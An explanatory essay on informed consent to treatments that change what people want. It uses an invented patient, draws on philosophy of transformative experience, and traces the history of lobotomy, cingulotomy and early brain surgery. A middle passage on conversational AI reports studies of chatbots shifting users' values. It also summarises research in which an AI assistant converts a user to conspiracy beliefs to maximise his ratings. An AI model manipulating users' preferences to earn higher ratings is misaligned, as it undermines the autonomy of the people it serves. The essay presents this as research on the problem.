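# Consent to AI that changes what people want, and the record of lobotomy, cingulotomy and deep brain stimulation

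## What consent requires when a treatment changes the person who consents

Informed consent is permission for a treatment, given by a patient who is able to decide, knows what matters about the treatment and is free to refuse it. It assumes, usually correctly, that the person who weighs the benefits and harms beforehand has much the same values as the person who will live with them. That assumption can fail with some brain treatments, which relieve distress but can also cause motivation change, a lasting change in what the patient wants, cares about or is driven to do.

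Ruth, an invented patient, is a 46-year-old violin maker who has had severe depression for eleven years. Her doctor offers a course of brain treatment, explains the risks and the chance of relief, and mentions that some patients' interests change. Ruth agrees because she wants to be well enough to go back to making violins. Six weeks later she sleeps through the night and no longer dreads the morning. She has not been to the workshop, but she feels no hurry and tells the doctor to continue the treatment. After a year she has sold her tools. She remembers that violins were the centre of her life, but says calmly that the loss doesn't matter and that she would choose the treatment again. Her brother thinks the doctors have cured her but have also taken away her love of the work, so that she can no longer miss it.

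Ruth has judged the treatment three times. She consented beforehand, when she prized her work and did not know she would give it up. She approved during the change, when the treatment had already lifted her mood and perhaps dulled her interests, but before she could see where it was heading. Her later endorsement, the approval of a person who has already undergone the change, draws on first-hand knowledge of the result and on standards the treatment helped to produce. She said yes each time, and nobody lied to her or forced her, but at the start she was agreeing to a return to the bench.

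### Beliefs, moods and desires

A belief is something a person takes to be true, and Ruth's beliefs about violins are intact. She can still tell good spruce from bad. A mood is a general feeling, such as gloom or ease, that affects how everything seems without being about anything in particular. Ruth's mood improved, which was the purpose of the treatment. A desire is a pull towards doing or having something, and Ruth no longer wants to make violins. If she had given them up because of a false belief, such as that nobody buys them any more, evidence could have corrected it, but no overlooked fact will show her that she ought to miss her work.

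Wanting, the drive to seek something, and liking, the pleasure it gives, can also change independently. Experimenters have separated the two in the laboratory. If her brother put a half-carved scroll in Ruth's hands, she might enjoy an hour with the gouge as much as ever and still never look for another scroll to carve. A doctor who asks only whether she still enjoys her craft could miss the change.

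People also have desires about their desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described these in a 1971 paper, which course notes from Pomona College quote at length. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a particular first-order desire. A second-order volition is a narrower kind of second-order desire, in which you want a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The doctor would like to feel an addict's craving, so as to understand his patients, but does not want the craving to make him take the drug. An unwilling addict does take it, while wishing that a different desire moved him. For Frankfurt, a person has free will when the desires that move her are the ones she wants to be moved by.

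Before the treatment, Ruth wanted to make violins and wanted to go on wanting it. Now both desires are gone, and she feels no conflict. If the treatment had removed only the first, she would wish she still cared and would complain to her doctor. Judged by inner harmony, then, removing both desires is better than removing one, which looks wrong. Frankfurt himself allows that the agreement between the two levels of desire may be "not his own doing but only a happy chance", and the Pomona College notes raise the question of whether it matters how the agreement came about. For consent, it probably does. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people also have preferences about what may change their preferences. Ruth might accept losing interest in violins because she had come to love boatbuilding, but still object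 to losing it as a side effect of a cure.

### What Ruth could know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, describes the general form of Ruth's difficulty. An experience is epistemically transformative if you can learn what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes a core preference or your sense of who you are. Paul uses "transformative experience" for experiences that are both. Her examples are having a first child and, in an invented case, accepting Dracula's offer to become a vampire. Someone facing such a choice cannot make it by imagining life afterwards, because she does not know what that life is like and the self who will enjoy or regret it has different values from hers.

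Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon (2023), in *Transformative experience and the principle of informed consent in medicine*, restate this in terms of expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose, using made-up numbers, Ruth knows that all patients recover but half lose their interests. She scores recovery with violins at 100, going on as she is at 40, and recovery without violins at −60, worse than the illness. The treatment is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−60) = 20, which is less than 40, so she should refuse. A year later, Ruth scores recovery without violins at 100. With that score the treatment is worth 100, and she should accept. More accurate probabilities would not settle whether to use −60 or 100 as the value of recovery without violins.

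The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Richard Pettigrew's proposal to combine the values of past, present and future selves, each with its own weight. Under this method, if the two Ruths agree on the other scores, she should refuse only when her earlier self gets more than three quarters of the weight. The answer is clear, but somebody still has to pick the weights. Paul also objects that the method treats one's future self like another person.

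Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) think Paul has made the problem too hard. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, they argue that you can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. If everyone who looks into a mystery box comes away pleased, you have good reason to look. This works well enough when looking doesn't change people's tastes. But the treatment may have changed the tastes of Ruth's fellow patients, so their satisfaction is weaker evidence for someone whose tastes haven't changed.

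The debate over psychedelic-assisted therapy, in which patients take a drug such as psilocybin under supervision, offers a reply closer to medicine. *Giving Consent to the Ineffable* argues that people who suffer deeply often know enough to consent, because they know they want to leave their present state and can understand what the transformation is for even if they can't imagine it. But *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* holds that such consent always takes a leap of faith about who one might be afterwards. The argument from suffering seems right about Ruth's depression, which she knew thoroughly and had good reason to want gone. It does not cover the violins, because they were not part of what she wanted to escape.

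Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon doubt that a fuller warning would have helped. One of their cases, adapted from surgical practice, concerns a cancer patient whose surgeons explained in depth how an operation on the mouth would affect eating and speech. Six months later the patient did not dispute the explanation but still felt a resentment that was hard to put into words. They also doubt proposals for "enhanced" consent to psilocybin, which would tell patients, for instance, that they may become more spiritual. They think more description cannot teach patients what they can learn only from the experience. That seems right about what the change feels like, but a blunt warning can still help a patient decide whether to accept the treatment. If the doctor had said that some patients stop caring about their work, Ruth could have replied that she would not accept that.

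### What her later approval is worth

The later Ruth's opinion deserves weight because she knows what recovery is like. But she would probably approve of a thorough enough change even if it was not good for her. In Paul's story the vampires all recommend becoming a vampire, and Paul wonders whether the bite has twisted their desires. Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, raises the further possibility that people who go through such a change lose access to what their earlier experiences were like. Ruth can report that she used to love her work, but if she can no longer recall how that felt, she is comparing her present life with a past she knows only as a set of facts.

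Ruth's gladness may not even show that the treatment was better for her than refusing it. A common test of a policy is whether it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein and Paul (2024), in *Freedom, Transformative Experiences, Law, and Testimony*, find that this test gives no single answer for transformative choices, because people might be happy either way. If Ruth had refused and gone on making violins between bad spells, she might have been glad of that too. Regret would tell us more, because she would feel it despite a treatment that tends to make people content.

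This does not mean that the earlier self should decide for the later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune, and who asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if he ever loses his ideals. His fear is understandable, but a rule that gave every earlier self such authority would also forbid people to outgrow their earlier values.

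Conversational AI raises the question now because it may change what people want through ordinary conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in a 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations with AI shifted preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations became personal. It is unclear how long such changes last. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports effects that endured, while *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that a shift in value priorities after a conversation of at most ten minutes faded rapidly.

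Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical version of Ruth's three judgments, for AI assistants that can influence the people they serve. Let θ stand for everything about a person that affects how she rates what happens to her. An assistant that tries to earn the highest total rating over n steps needs a rule about whose ratings count, and three obvious rules all go wrong:

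- Rate every step by the person's state at the start, θ₀. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. The assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, at −10 a step by his own later rating.
- Rate each step by her state at that moment, θₜ. Bob wants no conspiracy theories, but exposure turns him into someone who does. The first exposure costs 100 points and each later one earns 100, so over three steps or more the assistant does best by converting him.
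- Rate every step by her state at the end, θₙ. Now the converted Bob rates everything, including his own conversion, and converting him pays even in a single step.

Ruth's approval at six weeks resembles the middle rule. It has a practical advantage over her other two judgments because she gives it when she has some experience of the treatment and stopping might still make a difference.

### Capacity, surrogates and review

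Consent has three elements, which a Detroit court also used in its 1973 ruling on brain surgery. The patient must be able to decide, must know what matters about the treatment, and must agree without force or undue pressure. Ruth was able to decide and agreed voluntarily, but there was a gap in her knowledge. That kind of gap cannot by itself invalidate consent, because otherwise hardly anyone could consent to serious treatment. According to a post on a BMJ blog, the law already lets people accept high-risk surgery and donate organs despite profound unpredictability.

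Guidance from Britain's General Medical Council, quoted by Egerton and Capitelli-McMahon, says that a patient has the capacity to make a particular decision if they can understand the relevant information, retain it, use it to decide and communicate the decision. A patient with dementia may be able to decide about pain relief tonight but not about long-term medication. Doctors must presume capacity until they can show an impairment that interferes with it. Ruth meets the criteria for capacity at every stage, and would meet them again if her doctor offered to restore her old interests and she declined. They concern how she reaches a decision, not how she came by her values. Under a stricter standard that required patients to choose as a reasonable person would, doctors could overrule any unusual choice, including the choice to put violins before health.

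When a patient lacks capacity, a relative, guardian or court may consent as her surrogate. The surrogate then has to decide whether to follow the wishes she had before or the ones she has now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this problem in dementia, where the two often diverge. Ruth's brother would face it if she lost capacity halfway through the treatment. He remembers what she cared about before, but he would also need to know what she had come to want since.

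Independent review is approval by a board, tribunal or court with no stake in the intervention. Reviewers can check things that Ruth can't easily check herself, such as whether the doctor profits from her agreement or how many earlier patients gave up their work. But they don't know better than she does what that loss would mean to her, so their approval can support her consent but is a poor substitute for it.

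They can, however, set conditions on how the treatment proceeds. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit advised people who face big decisions to first take a smaller step that they can reverse, as couples do when they live together before marrying. Ruth might write down beforehand what she would refuse to lose, then pause at six weeks to go through the list with someone other than her own doctor. The pause helps only if her doctor can still stop or undo the treatment, which surgeons could not do after a lobotomy.

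## Lobotomy from 1935 to the 1950s: who agreed to it and what it did

A lobotomy, also called a leucotomy, permanently cuts connections to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Between 1935 and the late 1950s, doctors performed the operation on tens of thousands of people with severe mental illness. It was the first common form of psychosurgery, which is brain surgery done mainly to change emotion or behaviour. The operation changed what many patients wanted and cared about, and often someone other than the patient had given permission for it.

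### Moniz's theory and Freeman's operation

The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz thought that in some mental illnesses the patient's ideas had become stuck. Kotowicz's *Gottlieb Burckhardt and Egas Moniz* (2005) describes his theory that the connections between nerve cells change easily in a healthy brain, but that in an obsessed or deluded patient some of them have settled into fixed circuits, so the same thoughts keep coming back. He expected that cutting fibres in the frontal lobes would break the circuits and free the patient. He was particularly impressed by the case of a man whose surgeons had removed his frontal lobes while treating a tumour, and who had kept his intellect though his emotions had flattened.

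Moniz held that the nerve cells were normal, so no examination of the brain could show whether the fixed circuits existed, and he proposed no other test. Because his theory was about thoughts, it gave him little reason to ask what the same cut might do to a person's desires, although the tumour patient's flattened emotions were a hint that it might change them.

Gout had deformed Moniz's hands, so the neurosurgeon Pedro Almeida Lima operated under his direction. Between November 1935 and February 1936 they treated twenty patients. Lima drilled holes in the skull and at first injected alcohol to destroy the fibres. Later he used a leucotome, a rod with a wire loop that cut a core of tissue when he turned it. The patients came from a nearby asylum, usually had surgery on the day they arrived and typically went back within ten days. Moniz reported that seven were cured, seven had improved and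 six were unchanged. But he had followed the earliest patients for three months at most and the later ones for one, according to *A Controlled Study of Leucotomy*, a thesis written by the psychiatrist Ashley Robin in the late 1950s at Runwell Hospital in Essex.

The psychiatrist José Sobral Cid supplied Moniz's first patients and took them back into his care after surgery. He refused to send any more, and in Paris in July 1936 he described the patients as "diminished" and spoke of a "degradation of personality", opposition that Moniz attributed to jealousy.

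In the United States, the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts took up the operation in September 1936. They went in through the sides of the head and made larger cuts. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery* describes their free-hand technique, in which the surgeon pushed a calibrated instrument blindly to the midline of the brain and swept it through the tissue. Robin objected that in such operations the surgeon did not know where or what he was cutting.

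After the war Freeman adopted a quicker method, which the Italian psychiatrist Amarro Fiamberti had devised. He stunned the patient with an electric shock, slid an instrument like an ice pick under the eyelid, drove it through the thin bone of the eye socket and cut the nerve fibres behind it. The method didn't need an operating theatre. In the summer of 1952 a project in West Virginia lobotomised 228 patients this way in twelve days.

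By Freeman's own count, American doctors had performed more than 18,000 lobotomies by 1951. Discover's *Is Lobotomy Back?* puts the total at perhaps 35,000 American psychosurgery patients over some twenty years. Another commonly quoted figure is about 40,000 operations, of which Freeman performed or supervised more than 3,500. In England and Wales, more than 10,000 patients had the operation between 1942 and 1954.

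### What it changed and what doctors counted

*Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* lists the main mental effects as loss of will or initiative, indifference, loss of restraint in company, and trouble with planning. In 1946 Ström-Olsen, a psychiatrist at Runwell, reported more concrete changes he had seen after surgery, including selfishness, lessened affection, laziness, tactlessness, bad language and a weaker sense of responsibility. Many of these effects are changes in motivation, so a mother could still know who her children were but feel less for them.

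The physical harms were easier to count. About 2% of patients in England and Wales died of the operation, including 180 between 1947 and 1952. Seizures often began long afterwards. In one American series, 7.8% of patients had developed epilepsy by six months and 12.3% by two years, so a shorter follow-up would have missed many cases.

Early reports were favourable. A 1943 British account of fifty patients found none worse after treatment than before, despite an operative mortality of 4%. Robin remarks that the two who died were "presumably improved by death". Freeman and Watts's first patient, Alice Hammatt, had trouble with language and was disoriented and agitated six days after surgery. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) notes that the operation was still considered a success.

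The calm that followed lobotomy impressed hospital staff most. Among disturbed patients at Rochester State Hospital in New York, the share in restraint fell from 58% before lobotomy to 4% after it, and the share who assaulted people fell from 92% to 10%. The share with work rose from 8% to 52%. According to Baur's *Family influence and psychiatric care* (2013), the head of Devon's county asylum noted in 1943 that improvement in patients "degraded in habits" also spared the nurses some very unpleasant duties.

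Families looked for much the same things. In *Looking Back*, the historian Mical Raz (2014) studied Freeman's correspondence with his patients and found that everyone involved considered work very important. Freeman plotted it on a "life-chart" for each patient. One daughter wrote that her mother had "developed into a pretty reliable dishwasher". The father of a young man Raz calls Bert Langer reported that his son had no emotional reactions at all and was therefore "spared of any mental torment". The son was in an institution and had developed seizures. During one of them, he fell on a heating pipe and was severely burned.

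Langer's father may have been right that the torment had stopped. But a patient who no longer shouts may be at peace or may have lost the drive to object, and records of restraints and housework can't be used to tell which.

### Whether it worked

An obvious test is whether patients who had the operation did better than similar patients who did not. Robin collected the comparisons that other doctors had made and added his own. They disagree sharply:

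| Comparison | Operated patients who left hospital | Patients without surgery who left |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, out after one year | 85 of 228 (37%) | 5 of 202 (2%) |
| Friedman and colleagues, two years | 37% of 254 | 2% of 100 |
| Powell, West Virginia patients, five years | 22 of 71 (31%) | 37 of 71 (52%) |
| Columbia-Greystone and Rockland, two to four years | 18 of 97 (19%) | 5 of 44 (11%) |
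| Runwell, left and never readmitted, one to ten years | 42 of 198 (21%) | 38 of 198 (19%) |

Both of the first two results, which appear to favor surgery strongly, come from comparing operated patients with patients whose families had refused the operation. A family willing to consent may also have been readier to have the patient home. The West Virginia doctors gave their operated patients lectures on how to recover, held mass meetings for them, and sent 135 of them home, preferably within two weeks. Fifty of these relapsed within the year. In *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients*, Friedman and colleagues (1951) did not think the difference in time spent in hospital was large enough to matter much. When Robin checked their figures, he found that the two groups also differed significantly in sex, age and several symptoms.

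Powell's comparison probably errs in the other direction, because his unoperated patients seem to have been less ill to begin with. The difference in the Columbia-Greystone work was small enough to be due to chance.

Robin's own study is the most convincing of the five. He paired each of 198 operated patients at Runwell with an unoperated patient of the same sex and similar age and length of stay. The operated patients did not leave hospital sooner, stay out longer or move to better wards. Those with schizophrenia did leave more often at first, but more of them came back. Robin did not assign patients to surgery at random, so his colleagues might have picked harder cases for surgery. To check, he compared sixty pairs with schizophrenia and found the operated and unoperated patients alike in work record, family history, earlier remissions and response to electric shock treatment. A five-year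 controlled study in Canada, published in 1964 and quoted by Todkill (1999), also found no more remission than one would expect without the operation.

It is less clear whether surgery at least made patients calmer. A twelve-year follow-up of 25 matched pairs found marked improvement inside the hospital in 44% of operated patients and 4% of those who had no surgery. The operated patients were also significantly worse at judging a situation as a whole.

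### Who gave permission

The West Virginia comparison was possible only because relatives could refuse lobotomy. At least 202 patients did not have the operation that year because their families refused it, nearly as many as had it.

In Devon, too, the hospital asked relatives for consent. Baur's study of the county's records shows that from 1931 voluntary patients could legally refuse treatment but were not eligible to consent to it. The head of the asylum proposed to operate on chronically ill patients "if the consent of the relatives is given", and thought it fair to ask the relatives to help pay. He described the operation as very new, experimental and not without danger, but it is uncertain how much of this he told the families. The hospital's consent forms for an earlier treatment, deliberate infection with malaria, had left out the risks.

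Relatives increasingly asked for psychosurgery themselves, particularly after the radio reported Moniz's Nobel Prize in 1949. When the Devon hospital refused, some moved the patient to another that would operate. Requiring a relative's signature could therefore protect a patient from an eager surgeon, but it did little when the relative wanted the operation.

In 1941 Joseph Kennedy, father of the future president, arranged for Freeman and Watts to operate on his daughter Rosemary. She was 23, had a mild intellectual disability and had become hard to manage. The operation left her unable to walk or speak properly, and she spent the rest of her life in care. Howard Dully was 12 when Freeman operated on him through the eye sockets in 1960. His mother had died, and he did not get on with his stepmother, who took him to Freeman. Freeman diagnosed childhood schizophrenia, suggested surgery to change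 the boy's personality, and advised the parents not to tell him. His father gave permission. Dully told his story on American radio in 2005 and in a 2007 memoir.

Adults who could speak for themselves did not always fare better. IRE's *Forgotten Soldiers* (2013), citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former American servicemen, lobotomized roughly 2,000 of them during and after the Second World War. Its doctors considered themselves conservative and turned to surgery when insulin comas and electric shocks had failed. Roman Tritz, a former bomber pilot, clearly refused, whoever signed for him. He recalled that orderlies pinned him to the floor and that he fought until they gave up. According to Reason's *Feds Dealt with Mentally Ill Soldiers Following WWII with Lobotomies*, they came back on 1 July 1953, and the doctors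 operated.

Some patients did ask for the operation. Wilma Rogers, as Raz calls her, had tried at least six psychiatrists and several drugs before Freeman operated on her in early 1954. Some months later she wrote that she felt like "a spectator, watching a never ending scene of human life". She asked for a second operation and had it. At the end of the year, aged 24, she wrote to ask when Freeman would perform the third.

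### What the thank-you letters show

Freeman's papers also contain hundreds of letters and Christmas cards from former patients. A writer for History News Network who went through them was surprised that lobotomy patients could write at all, let alone eloquently, and that many praised Freeman and felt lucky. Raz found that Freeman stayed in touch with families for decades and they consulted him about their marriages and their own health.

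These letters are good evidence that not every lobotomy produced a vacant stare. They also show that families could judge a bad result kindly because they had seen how much the patient suffered before the operation. Freeman could be candid with families, as when he told Langer's father that seizures were one reason he had since changed his technique.

The letters are much weaker as evidence that the operation worked, because people too badly damaged to write sent none, and some families thanked Freeman for trying, whatever the result. When one patient died after a second operation, her sister thanked Freeman and Watts for their concern and was sure the patient would have done so too, "if she were able to do so".

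Some patients would have recovered without surgery. At Runwell, 38 of the 198 patients who had no surgery left hospital and stayed out, compared with 42 of the 198 who had it. If a surgeon had operated on those 38 without doing them great harm, each might have been sincerely grateful to him for a recovery the operation hadn't caused.

The operation may also have damaged the faculty patients needed to judge it, which would make their later endorsement especially unreliable. In 1947 the Swedish researcher Gösta Rylander reported that patients had no insight into their defects and always said no when asked whether anything unpleasant had changed. "Always" is too strong, since Rogers clearly described a defect when she complained of watching life from outside. Still, Rylander's report means that a patient's silence about a loss is poor evidence that there was none. Rogers, who killed herself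 in 1956, had wanted to believe in the treatment and went on asking for it, so her complaints deserve more weight than another patient's contentment.

### Why it declined

By the late 1940s doctors had many reasons to doubt the operation. In 1948 Diogo Furtado, once Moniz's assistant, presented a twelve-year follow-up of Moniz's second group of patients, which recorded relapses, seizures and many early deaths. Moniz said this was the first he had heard of it. He received the Nobel Prize the following year, on the recommendation of two Swedish specialists, one of them Rylander. The Soviet Union banned the operation soon afterwards, on the grounds that it had no advantage over other methods and did irreversible damage. *Prefrontal Lobotomy and Transorbital Leucotomy*, a comparison of 175 American patients, found fewer deaths and personality changes with the eye-socket method, but reported a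 high failure rate, frequent relapses and no valid way to predict who would benefit.

Doubt alone had not stopped lobotomy, but chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic drug, made it much easier to give up. French scientists discovered the drug's calming effect around 1950, and from 1954 the Devon hospitals tried it on almost all their patients, whatever the diagnosis. It had serious side effects, but doctors could lower the dose or stop giving it. The use of lobotomy then fell steeply, before Robin had finished his study and well before the Canadian study appeared.

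Better consent seems to have had little to do with it. Baur finds that patients in Devon had hardly any more say over the new drugs than over the old treatments, and that staff sometimes used chlorpromazine to quiet disruptive patients.

### Missing consent or missing evidence

Lobotomy patients could not have given informed consent even if doctors had always asked them, because nobody knew the odds. Doctors did not ask Tritz, Kennedy or Dully, but Rogers requested the operation herself. She had already had one lobotomy when she asked for the second, and she wrote about her condition more clearly than her doctor did. Illness and desperation may have weakened her judgement, but a healthy person would have lacked the same information. Freeman and Watts wrote in 1942 that controlled studies were important, yet American doctors performed many thousands of lobotomies before anyone carried out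 a good controlled study.

Some historians excuse lobotomy on the grounds that hospitals were overcrowded and psychiatrists had nothing else to offer, an argument that Literary Hub's *A Brief and Awful History* rejects. Doctors could have compared surgery with figures published in the late 1930s for patients who received no special treatment. In one series of 626 people with psychosis, half recovered or improved. Moniz's 70% cured or improved looks less impressive beside that, especially since it was measured after three months or less. His patients were of a different kind, so the comparison was not conclusive, but given these figures, doctors should have asked for a proper comparison before operating on thousands.

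The lack of evidence probably did more harm than the failure to ask patients for permission. In West Virginia, nearly half the families in the comparison refused even while the project's doctors were promoting surgery. If those doctors had known that patients did about as well without it, and had told the families, few of the others would probably have agreed. Asking each patient for permission while still promising a cure would have spared Tritz, but not Rogers, and probably not many other desperate people.

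Still, evidence would not have been enough. Even if Robin had found that lobotomy doubled the rate of discharge, it would have been wrong to hold Tritz down, and Rosemary Kennedy's father could not have learned from that rate whether she would accept the likely losses. Doctors also chose to measure restraints, housework and days in hospital, which mattered a great deal to nurses and relatives. Sobral Cid had complained of damaged personalities within months of the first operations, so the harm was already known. If doctors had needed each patient's agreement, more of them might have had to find out what patients feared losing and then check whether they lost it.

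## Cingulotomy and early brain electrodes: smaller operations and their effects on motivation

Before hospitals gave up lobotomy, some surgeons were already looking for an operation that would calm patients as lobotomy did but destroy much less of the brain. Experiments on monkeys suggested targeting the cingulate region, a band of tissue on the inner face of each half of the brain, because stimulating it electrically altered the animals' bodily signs of emotion. According to *Magnetic Resonance-Guided Focused Ultrasound Surgery for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorders*, Whitty and colleagues then removed the front part of this region in 24 patients. Four of them had significant improvement in their obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which unwanted thoughts keep returning and the patient feels driven to repeat acts such as washing or checking.

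Surgeons also tried the operation for severe pain, and in 1962 Foltz and White reported that it eased their pain patients' anxiety or depression as well. H. Thomas Ballantine, a neurosurgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, took up cingulotomy for mental illness at about the same time. He describes its results in 61 psychiatric patients in *Cingulotomy for chronic neuropsychiatric illness and intractable pain* (1965), a United States Public Health Service film.

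Foltz, White and Ballantine all used stereotactic surgery, which Ernest Spiegel and Henry Wycis had introduced for human patients in Philadelphia in 1947. The surgeon fixes a rigid frame to the patient's head and uses X-rays, or nowadays scans, to locate the target relative to the frame. The surgeon then sets the target's three coordinates (left to right, front to back, and top to bottom) on the frame, and a guide holds a thin probe on a straight path to the target, so the surgeon doesn't have to cut blindly as Freeman did.

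### How surgeons perform a cingulotomy

The psychiatrist Darin Dougherty and colleagues (2002), in *Prospective Long-Term Follow-Up of 44 Patients Who Received Cingulotomy*, describe the operation as the Boston hospital performed it from 1989:

1. The surgeon drills two holes in the skull, each 1.2 cm wide, 1.5 cm to either side of the midline and 9.5 cm behind the bridge of the nose.
2. Guided by a magnetic resonance scan, the surgeon passes an electrode through one hole to the cingulate region, about 7 mm from the midline.
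3. An electric current heats the bare tip of the electrode to 80–85°C for 90 seconds, which kills the tissue around it.
4. The surgeon draws the electrode back by 1 cm and heats it again to extend the lesion upwards.
5. The surgeon does the same on the other side.

In nine patients whose lesions researchers measured, the destroyed tissue on both sides came to 3.6 cubic centimetres on average, less than a teaspoonful.

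The reason cingulotomy relieves OCD is uncertain. *Circuit-based neuromodulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Lauro, Palmer and colleagues, 2026) reviews recordings from the cingulate region in awake patients. Cells there change their firing when a task sets up a conflict, such as naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. After surgery, patients no longer adjust their speed to the difficulty they expect. Lauro and colleagues suggest that the lesion may stop a false signal that something is wrong and needs putting right. If so, cingulotomy relieves OCD by weakening an urge to act, and the worry is that it might weaken other urges too.

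The Boston team offered surgery only to patients who had exhausted the alternatives. Patients with OCD had to have tried at least three of the main type of drug for ten weeks each, added other drugs to at least one of them, and completed 20 hours of behaviour therapy. A committee of three psychiatrists, a neurologist and a neurosurgeon reviewed each case and turned away people who missed appointments or did not take their drugs as prescribed. The published results therefore come from unusually persistent patients.

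### Ballantine's patients and the national inquiry

In 1974 Congress set up a national commission to study, among other things, how psychosurgery affected patients. The psychologists Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin and the neurologist Thomas Twitchell, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, were already examining patients Ballantine had operated on. They took no part in deciding who had surgery. The commission paid them to expand the study, and their results appear in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977).

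Teuber's team examined 34 adults after cingulotomy, including 18 they had also tested beforehand. Nine of the 11 patients with persistent pain had complete or nearly complete relief. Five of the seven with depression had full or partial relief. Results were mixed in the other 16, who had OCD or other psychiatric disorders. All but two of the pain and depression patients would recommend the operation, and all of them greatly preferred it to electric shock treatment. The team tested memory, language, attention and reasoning and found only one loss, in learning a maze by touch. This loss usually faded with time.

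Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack of Boston University led the commission's other study, which covered 27 patients of three other surgeons. Fourteen had done very well and would have the operation again in similar circumstances. Another seven had improved moderately.

The commission pooled the two groups and reported that more than half of the 61 adults had improved significantly, while some were unchanged and a few were worse. The patients had undergone four main kinds of operation between 1965 and 1975. The commission also reported that none had a significant neurological or psychological impairment attributable to surgery, but this claim seems too strong. Three patients with no earlier brain injury or seizures had seizures after surgery, and one of them needed continuing medication. Mirsky's patients also did worse than a comparison group on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes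 without warning, and trouble with that test can indicate frontal-lobe damage.

The pooled result is encouraging, but a patient could have learned little from it about her own chances. It combines cingulotomy with cuts beneath the frontal lobes, ultrasonic lesions and operations on several targets at once, and many patients had had more than one operation. Mirsky had only eight unoperated patients for comparison. He found his subjects through surgeons who agreed to write to them, and saw only those who returned a consent form. Four of Ballantine's patients declined to join Teuber's study. People who regretted the surgery may have been less willing to take part.

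Nobody could separate the effect of the lesion from that of the surgeon. The commission noted how attentive these surgeons were and how devoted their patients were in return, and thought this might play a central part in the results. Teuber warned that years of illness and earlier treatment had left many patients with so many handicaps that a further loss from surgery might not show.

Still, these studies were much better than what surgeons usually published. For the commission, the psychologist Elliot Valenstein surveyed 152 articles on the results of psychosurgery, and 54% reported no results from objective tests.

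### Results from the 1980s to 2026

Later researchers used standard scales and followed patients for longer. Dougherty's team counted a patient with OCD as a responder if symptoms fell by at least 35% on the usual scale, the patient felt moderately or much better, and the patient did not credit another treatment for the improvement. About seven months after a first cingulotomy, five of the 44 patients (11%) met these criteria. At an average of 32 months, 14 did (32%), and another six (14%) had responded partially. By then, 18 of the 44 had undergone more than one cingulotomy.

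*Limbic system surgery for treatment-refractory obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2013) reports on 64 consecutive patients at the same hospital, presumably including most of those 44. After an average of more than five years, 47% had a full response and 22% a partial one, though 30 patients had had a further operation. In July 2026 Lauro and colleagues still listed this as the largest study of its kind.

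*Prospective assessment of stereotactic ablative surgery* (2008) found partial or substantial benefit in about 75% of patients with severe depression. According to NEJM Clinician, the study had 33 patients, 16 of whom had further surgery after responding poorly to a first cingulotomy.

None of these studies compared the operation with a sham, in which the surgeon would drill the holes but make no lesion. Most of the OCD patients also kept taking drugs, so the surgery may have helped a previously ineffective drug to work. The only randomised, sham-controlled trial of a brain lesion for OCD tested a different operation, capsulotomy, which cuts fibres running between the frontal lobes and deeper structures. Eight patients received lesions made with focused radiation, without opening the skull, and eight received a sham. More patients responded to the real treatment. Cingulotomy probably does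 help some patients, because people who had been ill for years despite every available treatment were unlikely to recover in such numbers by chance, but nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the lesion.

The success rate also depends on how improvement is measured. *Surgical treatment of obsessive compulsive disorders* gives an improvement rate of 60–70% on subjective scales and 30–45% on validated ones. A surgeon could honestly quote either range to someone deciding whether to have the operation.

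### What patients do when nobody asks them

Most tests of mental ability begin with an instruction, so a patient who has lost some initiative may still do well on them. The neuropsychologist Ronald Cohen and his colleagues therefore looked for ways to measure what patients did without being told to.

*Alteration of Intention and Self-Initiated Action Associated With Bilateral Anterior Cingulotomy* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 1999) compared 18 patients in Massachusetts who had had a cingulotomy for chronic pain at least a year earlier with 20 pain-clinic patients who had not had the operation. None of the cingulotomy patients had a psychiatric history before the pain began. The researchers counted how often each patient volunteered a complete phrase or sentence that was not an answer to a question during half an hour of an ordinary interview. They also gave each patient five minutes to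 draw as many different designs as possible on a blank sheet of paper, then five minutes to build as many objects as possible from 100 construction-toy pieces.

The cingulotomy patients volunteered fewer remarks, drew fewer designs and built fewer objects than patients who had not had the surgery. The difference in remarks was the clearest, and chance alone would produce one that large less than once in a thousand times. The two groups did not differ significantly in intelligence, memory or language. Using only the number of remarks and a test of resisting distraction, the researchers correctly identified whether a patient had had surgery in about 84% of cases, when tested on patients whose data had not been used to fit the method.

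The patients had chosen their own treatment, so the groups may have differed in unmeasured ways, and the examiners knew who had had the operation. That matters most for the interview, because an interviewer who expects a quiet patient may give them fewer chances to speak. But 12 of the patients had also taken the tests before surgery, when they did about as well as the comparison group. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (1999), in *Impairments of attention after cingulotomy*, retested 12 pain patients three and twelve months after the operation. By twelve months, their early problems with attention and planning had mostly cleared up, but the loss of spontaneous action remained.

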